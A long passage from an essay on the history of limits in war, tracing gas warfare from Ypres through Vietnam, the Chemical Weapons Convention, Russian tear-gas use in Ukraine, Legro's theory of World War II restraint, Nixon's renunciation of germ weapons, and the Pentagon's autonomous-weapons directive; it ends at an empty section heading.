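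The attack opened a four-mile gap in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves to use it. Historians generally consider the Allied propaganda figure of 5,000 dead exaggerated.

### From condemnation to Loos

Within a day of the German gas attack, the British commander in France, Sir John French, asked London for the means to retaliate. Lord Kitchener, the war minister, replied that using gas was against the rules of war and that he would have to consult the government "before we fall to the level of the degraded Germans". He sent two civilian scientists to France, who identified the gas. When they returned, he told one of them to "do his damnedest" to help Britain retaliate.

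Prime Minister Herbert Asquith partly accepted the German reading in private. He told King George V on 26 April that because the gas came from cylinders, its use was perhaps not "an infraction of the literal terms" of the Hague agreement. If he was right, Britain could also use cylinders without claiming a right to retaliate. But the government had told the public that Germany had broken the law, and newspapers were printing graphic accounts of men choking. Ministers therefore defended British gas as a reply to a German crime. On 18 May Kitchener told the House of Lords that British troops would be at an unjustifiable disadvantage without similar methods.

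Some officers disliked using gas but accepted it for the same reason. Lieutenant-General Charles Fergusson, a British corps commander, called gas a cowardly weapon but thought Britain must copy the enemy's use of it if it could not win otherwise.

British forces released chlorine at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915, five months after Ypres. In places the cloud changed direction and gassed hundreds of their own men. By Schmidt's account, Britain lost more than 50,000 men in the battle, took some 3,000 prisoners, and captured three miles of ground that it then lost. Gas was only one cause of the failure, but it did not give Britain the advantage that Kitchener had feared leaving to the enemy.

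At Loos, Britain also used a new mortar to fire gas projectiles, which the exemption Germany claimed for cylinders did not cover. Schmidt, following earlier historians, considers this the first breach of the literal terms of the 1899 promise. The French tear-gas grenades may have been an earlier breach, depending on whether tear gas is "deleterious". The cylinder argument mattered for about a year, and by the end of the war the armies had fired an estimated 66 million gas shells.

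Kitchener's case for retaliating with gas was much stronger than Falkenhayn's case for using it first, because Germany had certainly broken the limit and showed no sign of stopping. But the third premise, that the limit prevented an adequate defence, was questionable, because respirators were lawful and soon protected men well against chlorine. Each side then looked for gases that would defeat the other's masks, and chemical warfare kept widening until the armistice stopped it.

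After the war, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 set a broader ban on the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and similar materials, however an army delivered them. It did not ban making or storing them. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, negotiators found no legal way to regulate the production of chemicals that industry also needed. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who used it first, so in effect they promised only not to start. The main armies kept that promise against each other in Europe from 1939 to 1945. But the words "other gases" left it unclear whether the ban covered tear gas.

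### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

The United States had signed but not ratified the Geneva Protocol when it began spraying herbicides in Vietnam in the early 1960s. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised President Kennedy in 1961 that using defoliants broke no rule on chemical warfare, and cited Britain's use of them in Malaya. Kennedy approved a limited programme. Washington at first chose which crops to destroy, but later left that decision to the ambassador and the military commander in Saigon. American forces sprayed nearly 20 million gallons of herbicide over about ten years.

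Tear gas followed a similar course. When reporters revealed in March 1965 that South Vietnamese troops were using American-supplied gas, Rusk said this was riot control, not gas warfare. He gave the example of guerrillas mixed in with civilians, where the alternative to gas was artillery or bombs. He did not expect troops to use gas in ordinary military operations.

That September a Marine battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Leon Utter, used tear gas to clear tunnels and bunkers that held women and children as well as guerrillas. His superiors had not authorised this, but his decision probably saved lives, and an inquiry cleared him. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, then asked for general permission to use tear gas and received it that autumn. In February 1966 American helicopters dropped tear gas on enemy positions before bombers struck the area. Such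 attacks were meant to drive soldiers out of their bunkers into the open, where bombs and shells would kill more of them.

In under a year, American officials had gone from permitting tear gas as an alternative to killing to using it to help kill. They did not need to change the definition, because it depended on the substance. Police at home used the same gas, so its use in Vietnam counted as riot control even when there was no riot. Westmoreland's general permission was much like the blanket approval that Secretary of the Army Wilber Brucker had given in 1959 for drug tests on soldiers.

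The enemy's use of gas played little part in this. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an interagency study for President Nixon, records that the other side had used only "small quantities of tear gas". American officers instead cited the enemy's practice of fighting from tunnels and among villagers. That is a claim about an opponent's advantage, but the opponent had gained it without breaking the limit on gas.

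The American position had some merit, because a ban that lets an army burn people out of a tunnel but not use tear gas on them is hard to defend. But soldiers under attack can't tell which gas is being used, so tear gas may provoke retaliation with something worse. The comparison with police work also fails once an army uses tear gas before a bombing raid, because police don't follow tear gas with a bombardment.

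### The UN vote and the Senate's price

In 1967 more than 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Johnson to stop using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, but US forces continued to use both. In November 1969 Nixon renounced germ weapons and the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals, and promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. According to the government's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), tear gas and herbicides did "not fall under" the renunciation.

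Other governments rejected this reading within weeks. On 16 December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3, with 36 abstentions, to declare that the Protocol covered all chemical agents used for their toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Only Portugal and Australia, which had troops in Vietnam, joined the United States in voting against. The resolution was not binding, and many American allies abstained. Britain had said in 1930 that the Protocol covered tear gas, but in 1970 it announced that this did not apply to CS, the modern kind that its forces were using in Northern Ireland.

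Evidence of harm to people and land did more than the legal argument to end American herbicide spraying, which stopped in 1971. In April 1970 the Pentagon suspended the use of Agent Orange, the most common herbicide, after tests linked one of its ingredients to birth defects in laboratory animals. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program* (1971) still called the ban temporary. Officials debated whether to lift it and made the question part of a study of what to allow after Vietnam.

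The legal argument delayed Senate approval of the Protocol. Nixon submitted the treaty in August 1970 with the understanding that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The Foreign Relations Committee refused to send it to a vote on those terms and asked him to reconsider, and it stayed in committee for more than three years. In December 1974 the Ford administration offered, as a compromise, to keep its legal interpretation but give up most uses of these agents as a matter of policy. The Senate approved the treaty within a week.

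The result was *Executive Order 11850* (Ford, 1975). Besides making exceptions for controlling vegetation around bases and rioting prisoners, it allowed riot-control agents where an enemy used civilians to "mask or screen attacks" and gas could reduce civilian deaths. The White House text also lists rescues of downed aircrews and escaping prisoners, and the protection of convoys behind the front from rioters, terrorists and paramilitaries. Most of these uses are close to the cases Rusk described in 1965. Ford gave up gassing bunkers before an assault, a use that had grown out of those cases, and moved the decision to use riot-control agents from the commander in the field to the president.

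American forces used the exceptions five weeks after Ford signed the order. Aircraft dropped tear gas on the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, before marines boarded it. By then, the crew was no longer aboard.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its exceptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, closed most of the gaps that governments had used since 1899. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and keeps only types and quantities that fit that purpose. The means of delivery, whether cylinder, shell or drone, doesn't matter. Members promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances" and can't attach reservations, so an enemy's breach no longer releases them. A government that wants to retaliate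 in kind must first withdraw from the treaty, with 90 days' notice.

Negotiators compromised on tear gas because nearly every police force owned it. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from using riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but lets them use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". It defines neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement".

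These rules clashed with two of Ford's exceptions. In 1994 President Clinton told the Senate that, under the prevailing international understanding, the Convention banned using tear gas to rescue aircrews among enemy soldiers or to respond when civilians were used to screen attacks. Military commanders and several senators objected. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that American forces could still use riot-control agents in several situations short of war between states, including some peacekeeping operations. It also forbade him to alter or eliminate Ford's order, which senators had obtained in 1975 as a limit on the armed forces but now protected because it was looser than the treaty.

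The disagreement returned before the invasion of Iraq. In February 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules on tear gas were a straitjacket, and described situations in which troops who couldn't use it might have to shoot civilians. Britain said its forces would not use tear gas in combat. This refusal mattered in practice because the Americans were planning to fight beside British troops.

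### The Moscow theatre and the 2021 decision

The meaning of the other undefined term, "law enforcement", had become urgent a few months earlier. In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian security forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into the building and stormed it. They killed the militants, but about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Officials would not tell doctors exactly what the gas was.

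Russia's health minister said the gas was based on fentanyl, a powerful painkiller, and that the Convention did not ban it. The gas was not a riot-control agent under the treaty, which limits that term to chemicals whose effects disappear shortly after exposure ends. Russia's defence therefore depended on the phrase "law enforcement including domestic riot control", in which the word "including" suggests that police may use some chemicals beyond tear gas. Critics answered that a dose strong enough to put armed men to sleep will kill some of the people around them, so this type of chemical was unsuitable for law enforcement. They also feared that armies would develop such agents, claiming they were for police use, and then use them in war.

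Russia had a serious argument for using the gas. The militants had explosives and could have killed everyone in the theatre. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the decision to use the gas had not in itself violated the hostages' right to life. It ruled against Russia because officials had planned the rescue and medical care badly. But the court was applying human rights law and did not settle what the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed.

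Australia, Switzerland and other members spent years pressing for a clearer rule. On 1 December 2021 the treaty's annual conference decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement. Russia, China and Iran were among those voting against. The decision took nineteen years. It is narrow, because it covers only aerosols and states a shared understanding without amending the treaty. But it removed the most plausible excuse for an army to stock such weapons, at least for governments that accept the majority's reading.

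### Tear gas in the trenches of Ukraine

*Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict* (Crowley, Dando and Jordt, 2024) dates the first reports of Russian forces using riot-control agents in Ukraine to February 2022. In May 2024, the US State Department accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and said the probable motive was a "desire to dislodge Ukrainian forces from fortified positions" (*Ukraine war*, South China Morning Post). American helicopters had dropped tear gas in Vietnam for the same purpose.

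Some of the evidence comes from the Russian side. The United Kingdom (2024) cited footage that a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today presented that May, showing Russian forces dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainians. UK Defence Journal's *UK addresses Russian use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* reports that a British minister referred to Russia's "public admission" of using riot-control agents. Russia officially denies using illegal munitions.

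The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, has examined samples at Ukraine's request. Its findings on three visits were these:

- OPCW (2024) reported CS in a grenade and in soil from a front-line trench, after an incident near the village of Illinka in September 2024.
- OPCW (2025) reported in February 2025 that every grenade collected from an observation post and a resting position contained CS or related compounds.
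- OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) reported in June 2025 that two more grenades, from near the village of Mariivka, contained CS or related compounds, and that a drone found with them carried traces of it.

In each case, two laboratories independently tested the samples. Ukrainian officials had collected them, which is a weakness, though the OPCW interviewed witnesses and checked the videos and the chain of custody. At Mariivka, a Ukrainian border guard had intercepted the drone's video feed and recognised power lines over the river between his post and the nuclear plant on the Russian-held bank. That is evidence of where the drone came from, but the OPCW's task was to identify the chemical, not who used it. The OPCW's findings confirm tear gas but not chloropicrin.

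The total number of attacks is less certain. Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW's Executive Council that it had recorded more than 9,905 cases between February 2023 and June 2025, and that 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care. It could not specify the type of munition in the overwhelming majority of cases. By November 2026 it had counted more than 14,000 cases since 2022, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia* (2026). Laboratories have tested only a handful of these cases.

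Unlike the United States in Vietnam, Russia has not defended battlefield tear gas as lawful. The Convention's wording leaves it little room to claim an exemption, so it relies on denial and counter-accusation. In July 2026 its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, accused Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin munitions in the Donetsk region that January and April, according to the Russian state media report *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* ("Russia awaits the OPCW's reaction to Ukraine's violations of the chemical weapons convention") (Алешин, 2026). Ukraine had said in 2025 that its forces did not use the types of gas grenade it attributed to Russia. Even if Tarabrin's accusation were true, it would not give Russia the right to use chemical weapons in response.

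A clear rule has made the practice harder to justify but has not ended it. In October 2024, Britain imposed sanctions on Russia's chemical defence troops, their commander and two laboratories, Chemistry World reported. The OPCW can open a formal investigation of use only if at least one member makes a specific and substantiated request, according to Arms Control Today.

On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published a 79-page report on its own investigation of the September 2024 tear-gas attack, which it blames on Russian troops. The OPCW helped with the investigation, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, reports that the OPCW found Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, and that Russia's envoy said the case rested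 on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel.

Eight days later, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that they also asked for "the identification of perpetrators" through the OPCW. In 2018, after chemical attacks in Syria, members gave the organisation the power to name those responsible for such attacks. A government investigating an attack on its own territory can ask the OPCW to help identify the perpetrators.

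## Why some limits held in the Second World War and others fell

The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors or penalties, but its ban on gas held better in the Second World War than two other limits that Britain and Germany had accepted. Both entered the war having promised not to use gas first, not to sink merchant ships without providing for the people on board, and not to bomb undefended civilians. By the end of 1940 each was sinking the other's merchant ships without warning and bombing its cities, but neither gassed the other's troops or cities in nearly six years of fighting.

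### Submarines and merchant ships

The submarine rule was the clearest of the three. A treaty signed in London in 1930, which the major powers reaffirmed in 1936, barred submarines from sinking merchant or passenger ships without first making sure the people aboard would be safe. Obeying it was dangerous because a submarine that surfaces to search a ship is easy to attack.

Hitler ordered his U-boat captains to obey the limits on submarine attacks because he hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Fritz-Julius Lemp's *U-30* torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro finds in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) that the fog of war explains little of the attack. The evening was clear, and Lemp came close enough to see that the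 ship had no guns. He falsely claimed that it had been zigzagging and showing no lights.

Legro doubts that Lemp meant to sink a liner and blames his training for the mistake. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, had taught his captains to attack trade aggressively, and they needed special instructions on the eve of war on what the treaty required. When news of the sinking reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy were sure that no German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz thought one of his captains might well have done it.

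Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the treaty. German submariners then cited those measures when they asked for more freedom to attack, and by October they were largely ignoring the rule when they attacked British ships. A German naval staff paper of 22 September suggested eroding the rule without cancelling it, by giving captains "silent approval" to sink darkened ships in certain areas if they wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz testified after the war that the navy never issued such an order.

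A British submarine also attacked the wrong target that month, sinking another British submarine. British crews had trained to hunt submarines, and their navy saw little value in attacking trade. In December HMS *Salmon* had the German liner *Bremen* within easy range. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the treaty required, but a German aircraft drove him off. The *Bremen* was in fact carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk it. Britain kept to the rule against Germany until the spring of 1940, although it had little to gain by breaking it, because its surface fleet had already cleared much of Germany's trade from the seas.

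The United States deliberately dropped its limits on submarine warfare. On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later justified the order by Japan's attacks without warning on American bases, ships and citizens. But Stark had told the Navy's commander in the Philippines in November to expect such an order if war came, so the decision was largely made before the attack. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost. Nimitz's evidence helped the German admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, where the judges found that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules but did not base his sentence on those breaches.

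### How the limits on bombing gave way

No treaty restricted bombing, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war to spare undefended civilians and cities, and they kept to that agreement with each other for about nine months. Historians still dispute whether the German raids on Warsaw and Rotterdam were terror attacks or lawful attacks on defended cities.

On the night of 11 May 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and four days later the British government approved a bombing offensive against Germany. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone in Britain had panicked under the pressure of the battle for France.

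Both sides still avoided each other's capitals. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed an aircraft factory and oil refineries east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Hitler sent the crews to the infantry as punishment. The next day Winston Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set out for Berlin. Germany began its sustained bombing of London two weeks later.

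Churchill may have known that the London raid was a mistake. It was very small, and he had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September. Legro also mentions David Irving's claim that British codebreakers knew Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, but notes that nobody has corroborated it. The claim deserves little weight because a British judge later found that Irving had deliberately distorted historical evidence. Another theory is that Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from Britain's hard-pressed fighter bases. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and the fighter force was not yet in its worst trouble.

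The limits on bombing civilians kept loosening after 1940. In February 1942 the Royal Air Force made the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers, the main target of its bombing. American air commanders had entered the war preferring precise attacks on industry, but in March 1945 their bombers burned much of Tokyo in one night and killed perhaps 100,000 people.

### Legro's explanation

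Legro argues that each armed service has a settled view of how wars are won, which he calls its organisational culture. The service promotes officers who share that view, and it plans, trains and buys equipment for the war it prefers. This culture also affects how the service interprets an enemy's breach of a limit. A service that believes in the forbidden method sees the breach as deliberate and already has the means to retaliate. If the service dislikes the method, its officers find reasons to call the breach an accident, and they have little to retaliate with anyway.

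The RAF had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's will. Its early chief, Hugh Trenchard, put bombing's effect on morale at twenty times its material effect, and was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him. Churchill had doubted that terrorising civilians could win a war. But in the summer of 1940 bombers were Britain's main way to hit Germany, and by July he could see no way to win without them. German airmen, by contrast, mainly expected to support the army. Even their heavy bombers had to be able to dive, which made them worse at distant raids on cities.

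Neither the British nor the German military wanted to use gas. British officers remembered it as a technical nuisance that had brought civilian chemists into their war, and the RAF didn't want to give up explosives and incendiaries to carry it. German commanders planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have slowed their advance and clogged their supply lines.

Both sides played down incidents that could have served as excuses for gas warfare. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło in 1939, killing several Germans, and the German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In 1940, when reports suggested that Italy might use gas in Ethiopia, the British War Office decided not to publicize any such attack. In 1942 it chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliation might expose India to gas attack.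 By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but Britain's Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence.

The worst incident was at Bari, in southern Italy, in December 1943. German bombers hit the harbour, where the American ship *John Harvey* was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany started a gas war. Von Hippel (2022), writing for the International Churchill Society, reports that at least 617 servicemen suffered gas injuries and 83 of them died. Nobody knows how many civilians the gas killed. The Allies censored the news, which probably helped to prevent escalation, but it also kept doctors from learning what had burned their patients, some of whom lay wrapped in blankets while still covered in oil and mustard.

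### How well the explanations fit

In a 1994 article, Legro tests organisational culture against three other theories of how accidents lead to escalation. The first is that escalation results from chance and confusion in battle. The second, the security dilemma, is that it results from fear of being struck first. The third, traditional organisation theory, is that militaries use whatever methods they have prepared. Legro examines seven outcomes: three submarine encounters, two responses to bombing, and British and German restraint with gas. By his account, the predictions from organisational culture match all seven outcomes, those from the security dilemma match three, and those from the other two theories match two each.

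The article comes from a broader study that also covers deliberate decisions. Legro's *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* explains that war is a hard test for his idea because most scholars would expect culture to matter least there. *Which Norms Matter?* (Legro, 1997) compares culture with the strength of international rules, judged by how specific they are, how long they have lasted and how widely governments accept them. The other main rival explanation is the balance of advantage. The table applies the three explanations to seven decisions, using mostly Legro's evidence, but the scoring is rough and is not his own.

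| Decision | Balance of advantage | Strength of the rule | Service culture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German submarines, 1939 | Hold: few boats, risk of war with America | Hold: clear treaty | Break | Broke |
| British submarines, 1939 | Hold: Britain relied on merchant shipping | Hold | Hold | Held until spring 1940 |
| German bombing of Britain, summer 1940 | Hold: Hitler hoped for peace | Break: no treaty | Hold | Held until September |
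| British bombing of Germany, May 1940 | Hold: Churchill thought Britain weaker in the air | Break | Break | Broke |
| British use of gas | Hold: fear of retaliation | Hold: treaty | Hold | Held |
| German use of gas | Hold: fear of retaliation | Hold | Hold | Held |
| American submarines, 1941 | Break: Japan relied on shipping | Hold | Hold: a battleship navy | Broke |

Culture correctly predicts the outcome in six of the seven cases, the balance of advantage in five and the strength of the rule in four. The figure for advantage is inflated, because an analyst who knows the outcome can usually find an advantage to match it. For example, gas worked best as a surprise, which was a reason to use it first. The strength of the rule predicts poorly mainly because the clearest of the three treaties broke down within weeks.

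The American submarine order is the main problem for Legro's theory. The US Navy, like Britain's, had neglected submarine attacks on trade between the wars, yet it gave up the limit on its first day at war. Its planners had seen how much Japan depended on imports, and the attack on Pearl Harbor left them short of working battleships. A service can evidently change its mind quickly when its preferred method is unavailable and a forbidden one seems likely to be very effective.

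Culture is also hard to measure separately from the choices it is supposed to explain. Officers may have disliked gas because they had seen it fail. If so, "culture" partly means low military value. Legro's best evidence against this reading is that the RAF stuck with bombing even when the results were poor.

### Gas from 1940 to 1943

Britain's restraint depended more on the military situation than its promise of 1939 implied. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, quotes a warning from a staff meeting in April 1940 that Britain might not limit itself to retaliation "when the gloves are really off". That summer, with an invasion expected, Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed gassing German troops on the beaches. He argued that any means likely to succeed were justified against an enemy who "recognizes no rules save those of expediency". One of his generals objected that people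 would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. The government prepared to use gas anyway, but the Germans never landed.

From 1942, Allied leaders turned to public threats. In May, at Stalin's request, Churchill promised to treat a German gas attack on Soviet forces as an attack on Britain. This alarmed his military chiefs because they had no way to check a Soviet claim that Germany had used gas, and a false or mistaken report could have started a gas war. In June, Roosevelt warned in his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942) that the United States would retaliate "in kind and in full measure" if Japan kept using gas in China. Japan continued, but the United States did not retaliate.

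When the British told Roosevelt about a further statement by Churchill in April 1943, he thought that one of his own would serve "no useful purpose", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (Dunn, 1943). But on 8 June he issued a "Statement Warning the Axis Against Using Poison Gas" (The American Presidency Project). He said that reports of Axis preparations were increasing, promised full and swift retaliation, and pledged that the United States would not use gas unless an enemy did so first. German radio answered that the Allies always create "an alibi for using weapons which are barred by international agreements", as the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943) reported. Each side accused the other of preparing to use gas, and both had prepared to the extent of holding large stocks for retaliation.

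The president's pledge to retaliate for gas attacks did not specify which victims it covered. In September 1944 a Jewish group, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, asked the American Joint Chiefs of Staff to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. According to Moon's *Pressing at the Limits*, the committee pointed out that the president had promised to retaliate for gas used against civilians as well as soldiers. The United States issued no such threat.

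### Germany's mistake about nerve agents

Germany had a real advantage in gas but did not know it. In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist looking for insecticides, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent. Two years later he made sarin, which was about ten times as toxic. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany's existed. Several of Hitler's closest associates, including Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann, urged him to use these weapons.

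In May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, a chemist who ran nerve agent production. Hitler said that only Germany had the nerve agent tabun. Ambros replied that the Allies knew about it too and could make more of it than Germany could. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros misread the absence of articles about the insecticide DDT in American scientific journals. Censors had stopped their publication, and Ambros may have concluded that the censors were hiding nerve agents.

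The account comes from the trial where Ambros was a defendant, and he had an obvious interest in appearing to have talked Hitler out of it. If the account is accurate, a false belief about an adversary helped keep a limit in place. Soviet officials later used an equally false belief about American germ weapons to justify making their own. But Hitler feared Allied retaliation, whereas Soviet officials thought the Americans were already cheating.

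### Churchill's request in July 1944

In June 1944 Germany began hitting London with flying bombs, and the government expected larger rockets to follow. On 6 July Churchill asked his Chiefs of Staff for a cold-blooded study of using poison gas. He argued that restraint gave the enemy an advantage, writing that he did not see why Britain should always have "all the disadvantages of being the gentleman" while Germany enjoyed the advantages of being the cad. He wrote that it was absurd to consider morality, since everyone had used gas in the last war and had now dropped the earlier limit on bombing cities.

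Churchill's minute has caused a long dispute. Langworth (2013) treats the claim that he favoured starting a gas war as a myth. Churchill asked only for a study, and said it might be weeks or months before he asked for an attack. But he was considering gas as a response to attacks with explosives, which would have been first use under the Geneva Protocol.

The planners reported on 26 July. They left moral considerations out entirely and advised against gas on military grounds, according to *Churchill and Gas* (Lewis, 2013), a letter to *The Times* by a British MP who has written a book on the period's military planning. According to Legro, the chiefs did not want to replace explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven, with gas. A 1974 newspaper report on a history of the war (in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive) says the study also covered germ weapons. Churchill was "not at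 all convinced", but said he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

Lewis takes this as proof that fear of retaliation kept gas off the battlefield and that moral feeling played no part. The report is weaker evidence than he suggests, because Churchill had told the planners that morality was beside the point. The absence of moral arguments from their paper therefore doesn't show how much they cared about morality. Churchill's own complaint mentioned parsons as well as warriors.

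### The American debate over Japan

By 1945, fear of retaliation gave the United States little reason not to use gas in the Pacific. Japan could do little to the United States in return, although it could still have used gas on Chinese troops and civilians. Japanese soldiers were fighting to the death from caves and tunnels, where gas works well, and nearly 7,000 Americans had died taking the small island of Iwo Jima.

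In late May General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, suggested to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that American forces might use a limited amount of gas on Japanese holdouts. He argued that gas was no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers they were already using, but recognised that public opinion would be a problem. Army officers studied gas for the planned invasion of Japan. President Truman had not decided to abandon Roosevelt's pledge when Japan surrendered in August, after two atomic bombs.

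Marshall's comparison is hard to answer on humanitarian grounds alone. Legro also finds it odd that the Allies came to accept burning men alive in caves while some of them considered gassing the same men illegitimate. Nobody can say whether the limit on gas would have survived a long invasion. The Americans held back for months after the threat of retaliation had faded, but much of their gas was far from the front, and generals who expect to win have less reason to change weapons.

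### Deterrence, usefulness and stigma

Deterrence explains much of why some limits held and others fell. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan gassed Chinese troops, and neither victim could reply in kind. Lewis makes the same point about the Nazis, who gassed Jews but not Allied armies. Deterrence explains less well why limits on bombing failed when those on gas held. In 1939 both sides feared for their cities and could retaliate, but the bombing limits fell within a year.

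The low military value of gas helps explain that difference. Bombers seemed to offer Britain a way to win, and gas did not. But many experts at the time thought gas was useful. A British review in 1939 predicted that chemical troops would be used more than in the previous war, and General Hermann Ochsner, who supervised German chemical weapons, expected gas to throw London into unbearable turmoil.

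Richard Price, a political scientist, adds a third explanation, that people had come to see gas as a separate and shameful kind of weapon. He traces this partly to the Hague declaration of 1899, which singled out asphyxiating gas before anyone had a usable gas weapon. The ban failed in 1915, but governments went on treating gas as something that needed special justification. Officers who expected politicians to forbid gas had little reason to prepare for it properly, and their lack of preparation made it look less useful. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence as usually understood can't account for the restraint by itself. Stigma helps explain why governments saw the first use of gas, but not the first use of a larger explosive, as crossing a line that would bring retaliation.

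Nina Tannenwald similarly argues that a taboo came to restrain the use of nuclear weapons. The United States used them in 1945, when there was no established taboo, but not in Korea or Vietnam, where its enemies had no nuclear weapons. Some American officials resented the change, and in 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told colleagues that they had to find a way to remove the taboo. Sceptics reply that Washington also feared a wider war with the Soviet Union or China, and that the jungle offered few good targets for nuclear weapons. In survey experiments published in 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about half of Americans preferred a nuclear strike on a terrorist laboratory when told it was twice as likely to succeed as a conventional one. This suggests that much of the public's reluctance depends on whether the weapon seems necessary, though officials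 may feel the taboo more strongly than voters do.

The three explanations for restraint in using gas are hard to separate, because each strengthened the others. The stigma discouraged preparation, poor preparation lowered the weapon's value, and the low value made even a modest risk of retaliation seem too high. Britain's 1940 plans to use gas on invasion beaches suggest that the stigma alone would not have restrained a country facing conquest.

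### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons completely. Without waiting for any promise from the Soviet Union, he ordered the military to destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons made by living things.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review that spring, when protests over chemical weapons and Vietnam were making the whole field a political burden. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, organised it. A panel of the president's scientific advisers recommended giving up germ weapons, and so did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger. Meselson and others argued that germs were unpredictable in battle and that the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. They also warned that poorer countries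 could learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep some offensive capability, but they would lose little by giving it up. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that spreads them. No major service had built its war plans or careers around biological weapons, and the money could be spent elsewhere. This fits Legro's account well.

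The military destroyed its stocks of biological weapons by 1973. The CIA, however, kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which a Senate committee revealed in 1975. Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which made the American policy a treaty obligation. No later president restarted the offensive programme, even after Soviet cheating became known.

Since then, the permission for defensive research has caused the most argument. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet to learn how well it would work. Officials called this defensive. Critics answered that the convention bans equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes, and that a country that found another government secretly building such a bomblet would probably not believe the work was defensive.

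## Human judgment over autonomous weapons

The main American limit on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban any weapon, whereas Nixon named what the military had to destroy when he gave up germ weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define that phrase, though it defines "failure", "fielding" and "operating state".

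The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them or require a human to approve each shot, though many people think it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes the first point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the second, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials have also said that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

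### What the directive covers

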